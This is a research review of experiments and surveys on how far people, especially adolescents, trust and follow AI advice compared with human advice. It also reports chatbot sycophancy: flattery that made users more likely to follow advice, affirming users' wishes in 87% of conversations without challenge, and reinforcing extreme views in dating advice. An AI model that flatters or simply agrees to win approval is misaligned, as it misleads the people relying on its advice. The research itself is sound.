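People's stated views of the source also differ from their views of the advice. Osborne and Bailey asked 95 online workers and ChatGPT to advise a friend who found it hard to be authentic when dating. Another 168 people then rated ChatGPT's answer and one of the human answers without knowing who had written which. On average, they rated the quality of ChatGPT's answer 6.02 out of 7 and that of the human answers 4.98.

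In a further study, 527 people rated the same ChatGPT text, which was labelled as ChatGPT's for some and as an online worker's for others. Its average quality rating was 5.41 with the ChatGPT label and 5.74 with the online worker label. People were also less willing to recommend the advice when they knew it came from ChatGPT (5.32 against 5.72). The AI label lowered ratings by about a third of ChatGPT's lead in the blind comparison, although the two studies had different participants. Osborne and Bailey used a single ChatGPT passage in these studies and note that they did not measure whether anyone took the advice. People who dislike the source might still follow it.

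### Trusting a person more but moving as far

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this by measuring trust and influence in the same people. In the first study, 189 adults in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The advice favoured either the selfish or the generous option, and participants were told that it came from either ChatGPT or a man with a PhD in philosophy.

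On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, and more trustworthy when the advice was generous. But whether the advice was labeled as coming from the philosopher or ChatGPT made no significant difference to how much it influenced their answers.

This does not show that the two advisors had equal influence, because the estimated difference between them has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, almost as large as the effect of the advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a much larger study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, gives some support. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more but still moved their judgments towards AI advice. The gap in trust was widest when the advice put the best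 overall outcome ahead of moral rules.

In a second study, Landes and colleagues tested whether a bad track record reduces a chatbot's influence. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and answered the dilemma again after reading advice on it. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be helpful to some participants and useless to others. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's quality at −33 on average and the helpful version's at 38.

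People who had used the helpful version of the chatbot and people who had used the useless version got the same advice on the dilemma, and the chatbot's record made no significant difference to how far the advice moved their answers. In the group with the helpful version, selfish and generous advice moved answers about 24 points apart. The margin of error suggests that a bad record reduced this gap by at most about 5 points. People who had used the useless version said they were less willing to follow its advice, even though it had just moved their answers about as far as the other group's.

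This seems to conflict with what Dietvorst and colleagues found, and the most likely reason is that the participants had different information when they decided. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and the human before seeing the forecasts that would count, so they could judge the model only by its record. The people who used AdviceAI could read the advice and see that it made sense. After the useless version gave this one sensible answer, its average rating rose from −33 to about 1. Young people using a chatbot also read each answer before deciding what to do with it. If they react as these participants did, the chatbot's mistakes in maths homework will do little to weaken its influence on a question about a break-up.

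The third study tested whether people weighed the chatbot's reasons or simply deferred to its recommendation. Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, with no reasons beyond a restatement of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Across those two groups, answers became about 8 points more selfish. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous, but the researchers had not predicted this effect and treat it with caution.

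Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Participants moved towards an option that the chatbot had recommended without giving any new reason for it, which is deference in the strict sense. But the case for taking an extra $100 is so obvious that spelling it out may have added nothing, and participants may instead have thought it through for themselves once the chatbot raised it. Reasons could matter more when a chatbot knows something the person doesn't, such as how many graduates of a course find work in the field.

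Participants in all three samples averaged about 40 years old, and the dilemmas were hypothetical. The studies show that trust ratings are a poor guide to how much advice influences people, but they can't show how a nineteen-year-old would respond to advice about their own future.

### Judging advice and having to decide

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from what participants had to do with the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which decision-makers, who had to accept or reject advice, preferred it from humans, while bystanders, who only evaluated it, showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan when a human recommended it, but they rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it. The preference for human advice was weaker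 when a decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

Osborne and Bailey's results might suggest the opposite, since their participants were bystanders and still marked advice down for coming from ChatGPT. But bystanders can care about the source on some topics, such as dating, even if it makes no difference on average across many topics. The results of Landes and colleagues are easier to reconcile with the meta-analysis. Their participants had to give an answer, but the decision was distant because it didn't involve their own laptop or uncle, so any advantage for human advice should have been small.

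Based on the meta-analysis, we would expect the preference for human advice to be strongest among people with a great deal at stake personally, such as students choosing their own degree. But that preference can limit a chatbot's influence only if the student has a human to ask. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot about their mental health had told nobody, so they may often have had no human advice to weigh against the chatbot's.

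## Do people act on AI advice about their own lives?

Most of the experiments described so far recorded people's answers within minutes of the advice, when changing their minds took little effort. Acting on advice about a career or a relationship takes more effort, and people have weeks to reconsider. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) questioned people two to three weeks after they had talked to a chatbot about a problem of their own. Three quarters said they had followed its advice.

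### The UK trial

In July 2025, Luettgau's team recruited 2,302 British adults through Prolific, in a sample that broadly matched the UK census. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they slept badly or thought they had chosen the wrong career path. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

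The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, the chatbot discussed the person's problem, and its instructions varied in three ways. It gave either general advice, as a good friend might, or specific steps, as a counsellor or doctor might. It had either a brief instruction to keep the user safe or a long list of rules, such as relying on evidence and referring people to experts. It also either had or lacked the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth condition was a control in which people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

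| Group | Said they had followed the advice | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Talked about a hobby | 59.5% | Yes |
| Talked about a problem (all eight conditions) | 75.6% | Yes |
| Problem, chatbot without personal details | 73.6% | Yes |
| Problem, chatbot with personal details | 77.7% | Yes |
| Health | 73.0% | No |
| Relationships | 70.5% | No |
| Careers | 64.8% | No |
| Problems people rated very severe | 62% | No |

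Among the three topics, only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, presumably because the two analyses counted people differently, so the topic rates are more useful for comparison with each other than as absolute levels.

Giving the chatbot users' personal details was the only change to its instructions that clearly affected how often people followed its advice. The effect was small, an increase of about 4 percentage points, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 8. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that it could be larger in everyday use, because commercial chatbots can remember many earlier conversations. They also think the details probably made the advice more feasible and useful, which would give people good reason to follow it more often.

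The other patterns are correlations. People's intention to follow the advice, stated right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later reported following it. They were also somewhat more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. Religious people, experienced chatbot users and younger adults reported following advice more often. An overall score for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice, did not predict whether people reported following the advice. In an exploratory analysis that split the score into parts, people reported following advice more often when the chatbot's replies contained more flattery or seemed written to win their approval.

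Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about a hobby. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice did report better well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true of advice about a hobby. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

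### Severity and stakes

For problems that people rated very severe, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People followed advice most often on moderately severe problems. GPT-4o also rated the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for stakes and found no detectable fall in how often people followed the advice as the stakes rose. They conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

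The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The estimated trend was downward, and its margin of error only just included zero. GPT-4o was told to reserve its top stakes rating for decisions such as marriage, divorce or a major career change, and only seven people received advice in the highest of the five stakes bands. The trial therefore offers almost no evidence about decisions that big.

Even if people followed advice equally often whatever the stakes, that wouldn't prove they were careless. Advice deserves more weight when it is more reliable, and the researchers found no sign that harmful replies were more common when the stakes were higher. High stakes are a good reason to check advice before acting on it, but the trial didn't record whether people checked.

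### What the headline figure leaves open

The 75.6% figure is self-reported. Participants knew the researchers wanted to know whether they had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was wanted. It was also easy to qualify as having followed the advice, because a chatbot can make many suggestions in a 20-minute conversation and someone who followed just one could truthfully say yes. People did report following advice more after conversations with a higher density of it.

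Much of the advice may also have been easy to follow. The instructions for specific advice gave examples such as building a habit, contacting a professional or avoiding coffee before bed. By this measure, someone who goes to bed earlier for a week has followed the advice as much as someone who quits a job.

The control group, 59.5% of whom reported following the chatbot's advice, was advised about hobbies instead of personal problems. The 16-point gap between the groups therefore shows that people report following advice about problems more often than advice about hobbies. People with a health problem probably have more reason to act within three weeks than people who chatted about board games. Measuring the chatbot's effect would have required a group with the same problems and no AI advice. The researchers also didn't record what people planned to do before the conversation, so the trial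 measured whether people followed the advice but not whether they deferred to it.

Luettgau and colleagues report no evidence of algorithm aversion, but they had no human advisor for comparison, and people might have followed a friend or a careers adviser even more often. The researchers also filtered out replies that a second model flagged as harmful, so the trial can't show whether people would have resisted bad advice. All participants were adults in one country who talked once to one model. A sixteen-year-old may have less freedom to act on advice about school or treatment without a parent's agreement.

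### A human advisor and real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) added two of the missing elements, a human advisor and a decision with real consequences. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a control group decided alone. The final sample, including the human advisors, was 572 adults with an average age of 39.

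Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but it didn't detectably change how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the margin of error is wide enough that the chatbot could have lowered donations by up to about £10.

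The chatbot seems to have adapted its advice to the participants. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. The chatbot affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never challenged it outright. People's initial preferences accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their final donations.

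People may often follow a chatbot's advice without being influenced much because it mostly recommends something close to what they already have in mind. That would also explain why Landes and colleagues found a clear effect of AI advice on moral dilemmas, since they decided in advance which way the advice would push. But this doesn't fully fit the UK trial, where people were slightly more likely to follow surprising advice. People may also be more open to influence when they bring a problem they don't know how to solve than when they are dividing up a sum of money.

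### Handing decisions over in real conversations

In both experiments, researchers told people what to talk about. Conversations that people start themselves show what they ask for, but seldom what they do next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used AI models to rate the conversations and summarise them in groups.

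One of the researchers' ratings covers users who hand over decisions or actions that depend on their own values. They rated this as moderate when a user regularly delegated some significant decisions, and severe when a user delegated many decisions across different parts of life. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. Milder cases were more common, especially on personal topics. The researchers found a moderate or severe risk of delegated decisions, delegated moral judgments or distorted beliefs in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

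Users most often delegated to Claude on personal relationships, followed by careers. Typically, the user asked what to say and Claude wrote the whole message. In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more, and Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users appeared to send these messages with little or no editing.

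Some users came back and said they regretted what they had done. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, saying the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

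The 0.018% is hard to compare with the UK trial's 75.6%. The trial asked everyone directly whether they had followed any advice. Sharma and colleagues counted only cases in which a user mentioned both the action and its problems in the same conversation, and their total included many conversations about code. They call their figure a lower bound. Someone who sent a break-up message written by Claude would not count if they were glad they sent it, or if they regretted it but didn't say so in that conversation. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

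Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of sampled conversations, users sought advice on what to do in their own lives. In 22% of these, they mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or online sources. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who people would have asked instead.

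Some evidence from real use suggests that people take more care when more is at stake. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones. High-stakes conversations were also almost twice as long. These results do not necessarily contradict the flat trend in the UK trial, since someone can rewrite a resignation letter thoroughly and still resign because Claude suggested it. Many of the tasks were work for employers or clients, and the researchers compared each rating with human labels on only ten conversations.

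### Trials that recorded actual choices

The best evidence on what young people do with machine guidance comes from university admissions, where official records show what they chose, though none of it involves a chatbot. In Chile, applicants rank up to ten programmes on a national platform, and an algorithm allocates the places. In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) found that close to 40% of applicants leave their favourite programme off the list. About 28% leave off programmes they would rather attend than have no place at all. The main cause was misjudging the chances of admission.

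The researchers collected students' initial lists while applications were still open and gave each student a personal website. Some of these sites, chosen at random, showed the student's chances of admission and the risk of ending up with no place. Students who saw this information were 10% more likely to change their lists than students in the control group. Among those whose first list would have left them without a place, the information raised the chance of admission by 44%. Students were also 34% more likely to be enrolled in the same programme two years later. These are relative increases, so the share of students who acted differently because of the website is much smaller than these percentages.

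Chile's education ministry introduced a version of the system nationwide in 2023. The researchers estimate that it roughly doubled the chance of admission for students who would otherwise have had no place. One of the researchers runs a company with contracts with the ministry.

Unlike the UK trial, this experiment recorded each student's first choice, included a comparison group that faced the same decision with less guidance, and measured an outcome that doesn't depend on memory. It shows that automated guidance can change a consequential life choice. But the websites mostly gave students facts to use in their own decisions, which requires less deference than following advice about which degree to take.

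*Personalized Advising for College Match* (Ye, 2022) tested guidance that came closer to a recommendation. Human experts offered advice to 5,647 students who finished high school in 2017 in Ningxia, a poor province of China, using machine-learning predictions of the students' chances of admission. Those who took up the offer got into colleges whose entrance scores were 0.6 standard deviations higher. Experts working without the predictions a year earlier had a similar effect. Because people delivered the advice, the trial can't show how much weight students would have given the predictions alone.

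The advice in Ningxia improved students' applications without changing which majors or kinds of college they preferred. The students seem to have relied on the advisers for facts about where they could get in. Following AI on such facts can be wise. In a later experiment, Ye asked 2,542 high school graduates to fill in an application for a hypothetical student, and a list produced with AI did better than all of theirs.

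A chatbot may also affect what people want. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days on exercises about their career goals, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. The researchers ran the trial first with community college and university students and then with a larger online sample. People who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans than those who used the journal. Since both groups did the same exercises, the difference probably came from the chatbot rather than from thinking about careers. Whether weaker commitment is good or bad depends on how sound the plan was. The trial measured career identity by questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed course or took a different job.

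Records of job applications could fill that gap, but only if some people receive no recommendations. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two experiments, in 2022 and 2023, in which almost 50,000 French job seekers agreed to receive algorithmic job recommendations. The researchers tracked clicks, applications and hires. The 2022 experiment had no control group, so it can show which algorithm's suggestions people preferred, but not whether they would have applied for the same jobs without recommendations.

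Researchers registered at least two trials of AI advice on degree choices in 2026. *AI and Study Choice* plans to randomise 15,000 students in Germany through an app. *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications* plans to give high school students in Greece a list of extra programmes matched to their interests and priorities, then ask what they think of it and what they intend to choose. Unless the researchers also obtain the students' final applications, they will not learn whether the students acted on the advice.

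## How do young people rate AI advice against human advice?

Young people tend to rate a chatbot's advice above a person's when they don't know who wrote it, but many favour the person's advice once they do. The best evidence for this comes from Norwegian studies of mental health advice, and Osborne and Bailey found a similar pattern among adults. Studies of dating advice, trust and a laboratory task give a less consistent picture, because a chatbot's rating depends on whether it is compared with, for example, a parent, a psychologist or an anonymous fellow student.

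### Dating advice from parents and chatbots

*An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports an experiment with 404 adolescents aged 13 to 17. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their plan in advance. Each teenager read three realistic dating conflicts from a relationship advice app, each with advice on how to respond. The advice came from a parent, from a general chatbot (ChatGPT or Gemini) or from AskElle, a language model with extra training in relationship advice. The researchers randomised which source advised on which conflict. The teenagers then rated how much the advice would help with coping, how likely they would be to use it and how trustworthy it was.

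The models' advice scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the parents' across these measures. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a model's advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a parent's about 58% of the time.

The researchers also analysed the wording of the advice and found that parents tended to play down the teenagers' feelings and treat their relationship problems as temporary and superficial. ChatGPT and Gemini were overly accommodating and sometimes reinforced an extreme view of the situation, which could keep a young person brooding over it. The best answers accepted the teenager's feelings but challenged their interpretation, then set out clear steps with examples of what to say. If a partner hasn't replied all day, for instance, an advisor might agree that waiting hurts, point out that there could be many reasons for the silence,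 and suggest a message to send.

ChatGPT and Gemini outscored the parents despite these faults. Teenagers' ratings may therefore partly reflect how supportive the advice feels, and supportive advice isn't always good for the person who gets it.

The order of the advice mattered too. Teenagers preferred the general chatbots' advice to AskElle's when it was the first they saw, but strongly preferred AskElle's when it came third. The researchers conclude that generic advice will probably become less effective as teenagers keep consulting a chatbot. Three scenarios are limited evidence for that. By the third, the teenagers also had other answers to compare the advice with, and someone who uses only ChatGPT would not.

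In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), AskElle's developer, a high school student, describes wanting a chatbot that did more than reassure people. A project page from the student's school, Alpha High School, also lists plans to market the app on a large scale once research has validated it, and a goal of generating a billion dollars. This commercial interest can't explain the main result, because ChatGPT and Gemini scored as well as AskElle on average.

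The experiment's abstract doesn't mention whether the teenagers knew which advice came from a machine. They may have been reacting only to the text, or they may have preferred the models' advice despite knowing its source, which would make them quite unlike the young Norwegians described below. The parents were at a disadvantage because they were advising on a scenario from an app and couldn't draw on knowledge of their own child. The experiment also left out friends, although more adolescents turn to friends (74%) than to parents (69%) for help with relationships, according to the same abstract.

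### The same answers with and without a label

Norway's government funds ung.no, a website where people aged 13 to 20 ask questions anonymously and psychologists, doctors, social workers and other professionals reply. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) compared the professionals' answers to 36 mental health questions from the site with answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. In autumn 2023, 123 high school students aged 16 to 20 were given two questions each. Each question came with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a professional, and the students didn't know which was which.

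Overall, 52% of the students recommended ChatGPT's answers and 19% the professionals', while 29% had no preference. The students also rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and more useful. Its answers scored slightly higher for clarity and for making the asker feel heard, but these differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Four fifths of the students were girls.

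The researchers also asked 31 of the professionals who answer questions for ung.no to judge the answers. Of these, 42% recommended ChatGPT's answers and 35% recommended the professionals', a gap that could easily be chance. Their recommendations didn't differ significantly from the students' either, though a group of 31 is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The professionals were clearly more critical, with 84% reporting at least one problem with the answers they read, compared with 49% of the students. They more often found answers too detailed or hard to follow, and ChatGPT's too factual.

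In June 2024 the same team tested the effect of telling readers the source (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2026, *AI aversion?*). They showed similar pairs of answers to 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21. About half saw no source, and the rest saw each answer labelled as written by either a health professional or ChatGPT.

Without labels, 39% recommended ChatGPT's answers and 27% recommended the professionals'. With labels, 24% recommended ChatGPT's and 46% recommended the professionals'. The remaining third or so in each group recommended both equally.

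The labels had less effect on the ratings of the answers. Without labels, ChatGPT scored higher on relevance, clarity, usefulness and making the asker feel heard. The researchers don't report standardised effects, but their test statistics imply differences of about 0.14 standard deviations for feeling heard and 0.27 for usefulness. These are standard deviations of the gap between each person's two scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.3 in the dating experiment. With labels, the professionals led by about 0.19 on making the asker feel heard, and the other three ratings showed no significant difference. Participants who knew that ChatGPT had written an answer found it about as useful as the professional's, but were much less likely to recommend it.

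In their written comments, participants judged the same texts differently when they saw labels. The share who complained that ChatGPT's answers were too general rose from 7% without labels to 19% with them, and the share who found them too factual and cold rose from 8% to 16%. Praise for ChatGPT's concrete advice fell from 34% to 22%. Among those who saw labels, 24% counted it as a strength that a health professional had written an answer.

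Brandtzaeg and colleagues suspect that the labels made people think both less of ChatGPT and more of the professionals. The recommendations can't separate these effects, because the two labels appeared together and either effect could shift a choice between two answers. The ratings for making the asker feel heard give a hint, since ChatGPT's fell significantly when people knew the source, while the professionals' rose by an amount that could be chance. A clearer test would label only one of the answers, or attribute the human answer to someone without qualifications.

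People who use ChatGPT know that an AI is answering, so the labelled condition is closer to everyday use. But they have also chosen to use it, and the people who distrust it most may never do so. The result applies most directly to services such as ung.no, if they begin to send AI-written answers and tell readers so.

These studies are limited as a general comparison of AI with professionals. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves. The professionals work under rules that forbid them to give healthcare recommendations, which may have made their answers seem less helpful. Nobody checked whether either source's advice was sound. ChatGPT's answers date from May 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current models would write. In the labelling study, the researchers excluded about a third of recruits because their comments were blank, nonsensical or otherwise inadequate, and those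 who remained may have read more carefully than most people.

The topic probably matters as well. Skjuve and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Young and colleagues (2024) had young people compare advice from peers, adult mentors, therapists and AI on relationships, self-expression, physical health and suicidal thoughts. Participants tended to prefer the adult mentors' advice, followed by AI's. They favoured AI on less sensitive topics and the mentors on suicidal thoughts. Both Norwegian studies excluded suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse to avoid upsetting participants, so they tested AI on the kinds of question where Young's participants liked it best.

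### Trust in AI as an advisor

Young people are more sceptical in surveys that ask about AI in general, without showing any advice. *College Students' Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Advice on Big Life Decisions* (Sacks, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) asked 182 undergraduates at Binghamton University in New York State about 46 life decisions. The students rated how much they would trust advice from AI chatbots, online message boards such as Reddit, and other people. They generally trusted other people most, message boards second and chatbots least. They trusted chatbots and message boards less on family and relationships than on other decisions.

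The researchers presented these results as a conference poster, and its abstract doesn't report how large the gaps were. Message boards such as Reddit ranked second even though the advice there usually comes from strangers, so a preference for people who know them can't fully explain the students' lower trust in chatbots. The students may value advice from someone who has faced the same decision, or like being able to read several opinions.

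A minority of teenagers rate AI's advice above their family's. Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents, mostly in southern Italy. Of the adolescents, 15% said they often or very often think AI can give better advice than their family, and 42% said they never think so. Among parents, 4% said often or very often. The two groups were in effect answering different questions, because a parent's "family" includes a partner and children, while a teenager's includes the parents. A similar share of adolescents (14%) often or very often thought AI could give them better advice than their friends could.

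Young people who think AI gives better advice don't necessarily ask for it. Only 8% of the adolescents often or very often asked AI how to behave in a particular situation, and 57% never did.

Adolescents asked AI for such advice more often when parenting was more authoritarian, meaning strict and with little discussion (a correlation of 0.34). They asked slightly less often when they felt well supported by their families (−0.18). In a smaller analysis of 47 parent-child pairs, Piombo and colleagues classed 38% of the adolescents (only about 18 people) as "at-risk users", who relied on and trusted AI more. Even this group's average answer was only about "sometimes" when asked how often AI gave better advice than their parents.

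These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show that strict parenting makes teenagers turn to chatbots. Teenagers who get into more trouble might both face stricter parents and want more advice. But Alison Lee described a similar pattern in her team's research during a panel discussion recorded by the Center for the Developing Adolescent. The team had expected the most isolated young people to have the most problematic AI use, such as turning to AI before people when upset. Instead, the number of people in their lives mattered less than whether they felt able to be open with them. A teenager who feels like a burden may know plenty of people who could give advice but not feel able to ask them.

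Trust also depends on what teenagers use AI for. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 chatbot users at three secondary schools in Shanghai, with an average age of 16. The researchers describe trust in AI as relatively high, but the average score was about 36, the midpoint of a scale from 12 to 60. Boys averaged 39 and girls 35. The survey didn't ask about human advisors, so it can't show whether these students would trust AI or people more.

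In follow-up interviews, the students mostly described using chatbots for schoolwork, and they trusted them most for it. One said they would definitely believe the chatbot if it disagreed with a multiple-choice answer they were unsure of. Another wouldn't turn to a chatbot for real emotional difficulties. Nearly all interviewees had received bad answers, including invented references, but few had stopped using chatbots as a result. The interviews suggest that a general trust score is a poor guide to how much students trust chatbots on life choices, since they may be thinking of schoolwork when they answer.

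### How far students moved toward ChatGPT's advice

Landes and colleagues found that adults trusted a human advisor more than ChatGPT but were not clearly influenced more by the human. Young people's recommendations and trust scores may be just as misleading about what influences them. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured influence directly with a judge-advisor experiment at Osaka University. The 87 students in the main experiment were aged 18 to 44, with an average age of 22.8, so most but not all were young adults.

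Each student read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some, a language model had written others, and the rest began with human text and ended with machine text. The student estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, before and after seeing an advisor's estimate. For 45 students the advisor was ChatGPT (GPT-4), and for the other 42 it was another student in the experiment. The advice was only a number, so fluent or sympathetic wording couldn't influence anyone. Students earned more for accurate estimates.

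The average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students, although both kinds of advice missed the truth by about 28 percentage points on average. The students' own first estimates missed by about 29 points. Because the advice was about as accurate as their own estimates, the ideal weight was about 0.5, so the students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight and their peers too little. This made little difference, as final estimates were off by about 27 points in both groups.

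In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added a third kind of advisor, university experts in linguistics.

| Advisor | Weight of advice, 2023–24 | Weight of advice, 2025 | Average error of the advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.51 | 28 |
| Fellow students | 0.33 | 0.32 | 28 |
| Linguistics experts | Not tested | 0.55 | 31 |

Students gave the experts the most weight in 2025, although the experts' advice was the least accurate. Unlike the students, the experts were not paid for accuracy, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. But the participants didn't know this or anyone's error rate, and seem to have judged the experts by their credentials. Each group had just over 40 people, so the narrow gap between the experts and ChatGPT may not replicate.

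The weight students gave ChatGPT fell from 0.59 in the earlier sessions to 0.51 in the 2025 sessions, even though the 2025 students used ChatGPT much more often. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect machine-written text had changed over time. More experience with chatbots may have made students more cautious about this task. But the researchers also moved a questionnaire about ChatGPT to before the task, and the participants were different, so the experiment can't establish why the weight fell.

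### A chatbot compared with whom?

Part of the disagreement between these studies disappears when the human advisors are set side by side.

| Human advisor | What young people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, on dating | Rated written advice | Models ahead by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Health professionals, source hidden | Rated and recommended written advice | ChatGPT ahead |
| Health professionals, source shown | Rated and recommended written advice | Professionals ahead on recommendations, level on usefulness |
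| "Other people", on life decisions | Rated their trust | People ahead |
| Unnamed fellow students, on news articles | Revised an estimate | ChatGPT well ahead |
| Linguistics experts, on news articles | Revised an estimate | Experts narrowly ahead |

Young people rated ChatGPT above humans with no visible expertise, such as unnamed students or professionals whose job titles the researchers had hidden. They rated it below humans whose relevant qualifications they could see. This fits the young Norwegians' comments and suggests that comparing AI with humans in general is often too crude. For example, a seventeen-year-old might reasonably trust a chatbot more than a classmate on university entry requirements, and a careers adviser more than either.

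The Binghamton survey fits this explanation less well, because "other people" covers everyone from a doctor to a roommate. When asked whose advice they would trust on a life decision, students probably think of people they know and respect. None of these experiments gave young people advice from someone who knew them, and a stranger's text leaves out much of what such a person offers. A sister who remembers the last break-up, for example, can ask how this one is different, and will still be around next month.

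### Minors' own decisions

None of these studies measured the weight of advice (WOA) when people under 18 were making consequential decisions about their own lives. The dating experiment tested minors, but they rated advice on other people's conflicts. The Osaka experiment measured WOA, but with adults and news articles. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, but compared two conversational styles of chatbot rather than a chatbot with a human advisor. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people got AI advice on their own problems, but all were adults.

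Researchers could begin to fill this gap by studying factual advice about a real decision. They could ask sixteen-year-olds to estimate the entry grades or drop-out rate of a course they plan to apply for, show them an accurate figure attributed to either a chatbot or a school counsellor, and ask again. They could then compare the students' course lists before and after the advice, much as the Chilean admissions trial did. Decisions about relationships or treatment would be harder to study, because an experimenter could not ethically give some teenagers bad advice to see whether they followed it.

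## Does deference to advice change with age?

Children take advice less selectively than adolescents do, but from about age 12 researchers have found only small or inconsistent differences between age groups. In two studies, younger adults followed AI advice somewhat more often than older ones. In a third, people over 65 tended to change their minds more than students did. None of the three studies can separate the effect of age from the effect of having grown up at a different time.

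The most useful evidence about minors comes from games that developmental psychologists designed before ChatGPT existed. The games did not involve careers or relationships, but they had right answers, so the researchers could check whether young people followed good advice and ignored bad advice.

### Learning to ignore bad advice

Moses‐Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, tested 107 pupils from London schools: 30 aged 8–9, 41 aged 12–13 and 36 aged 16–17. In each round of a game, participants saw 68 aliens in two colours for three quarters of a second, chose the more numerous colour and marked their confidence on a slider from "total guess" to "totally certain". In half of the 80 main rounds, a "space advisor" then recommended a colour, and participants could change their answer. They were never told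 whether their answers were right.

The game became harder for a player after two right answers and easier after a wrong one, so all three age groups were right about 70% of the time. The advisor was also right in 70% of rounds. Because the groups were equally accurate, the researchers could rule out lower accuracy as the reason younger children took more advice.

With these numbers, following the advice more often neither helps nor hurts. The participant is right and the advisor wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of rounds, and the reverse happens in another 21%. When they disagree, each is therefore right half the time. A participant who always switches ends up at 70%, and so does one who never switches. People gain from the advice only if they switch more often when their own answer is wrong than when it is right:

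final accuracy = 70% + 21% × (switch rate when wrong − switch rate when right)

For example, a participant who switched in 60% of disagreements when wrong and 40% when right would finish at about 74%.

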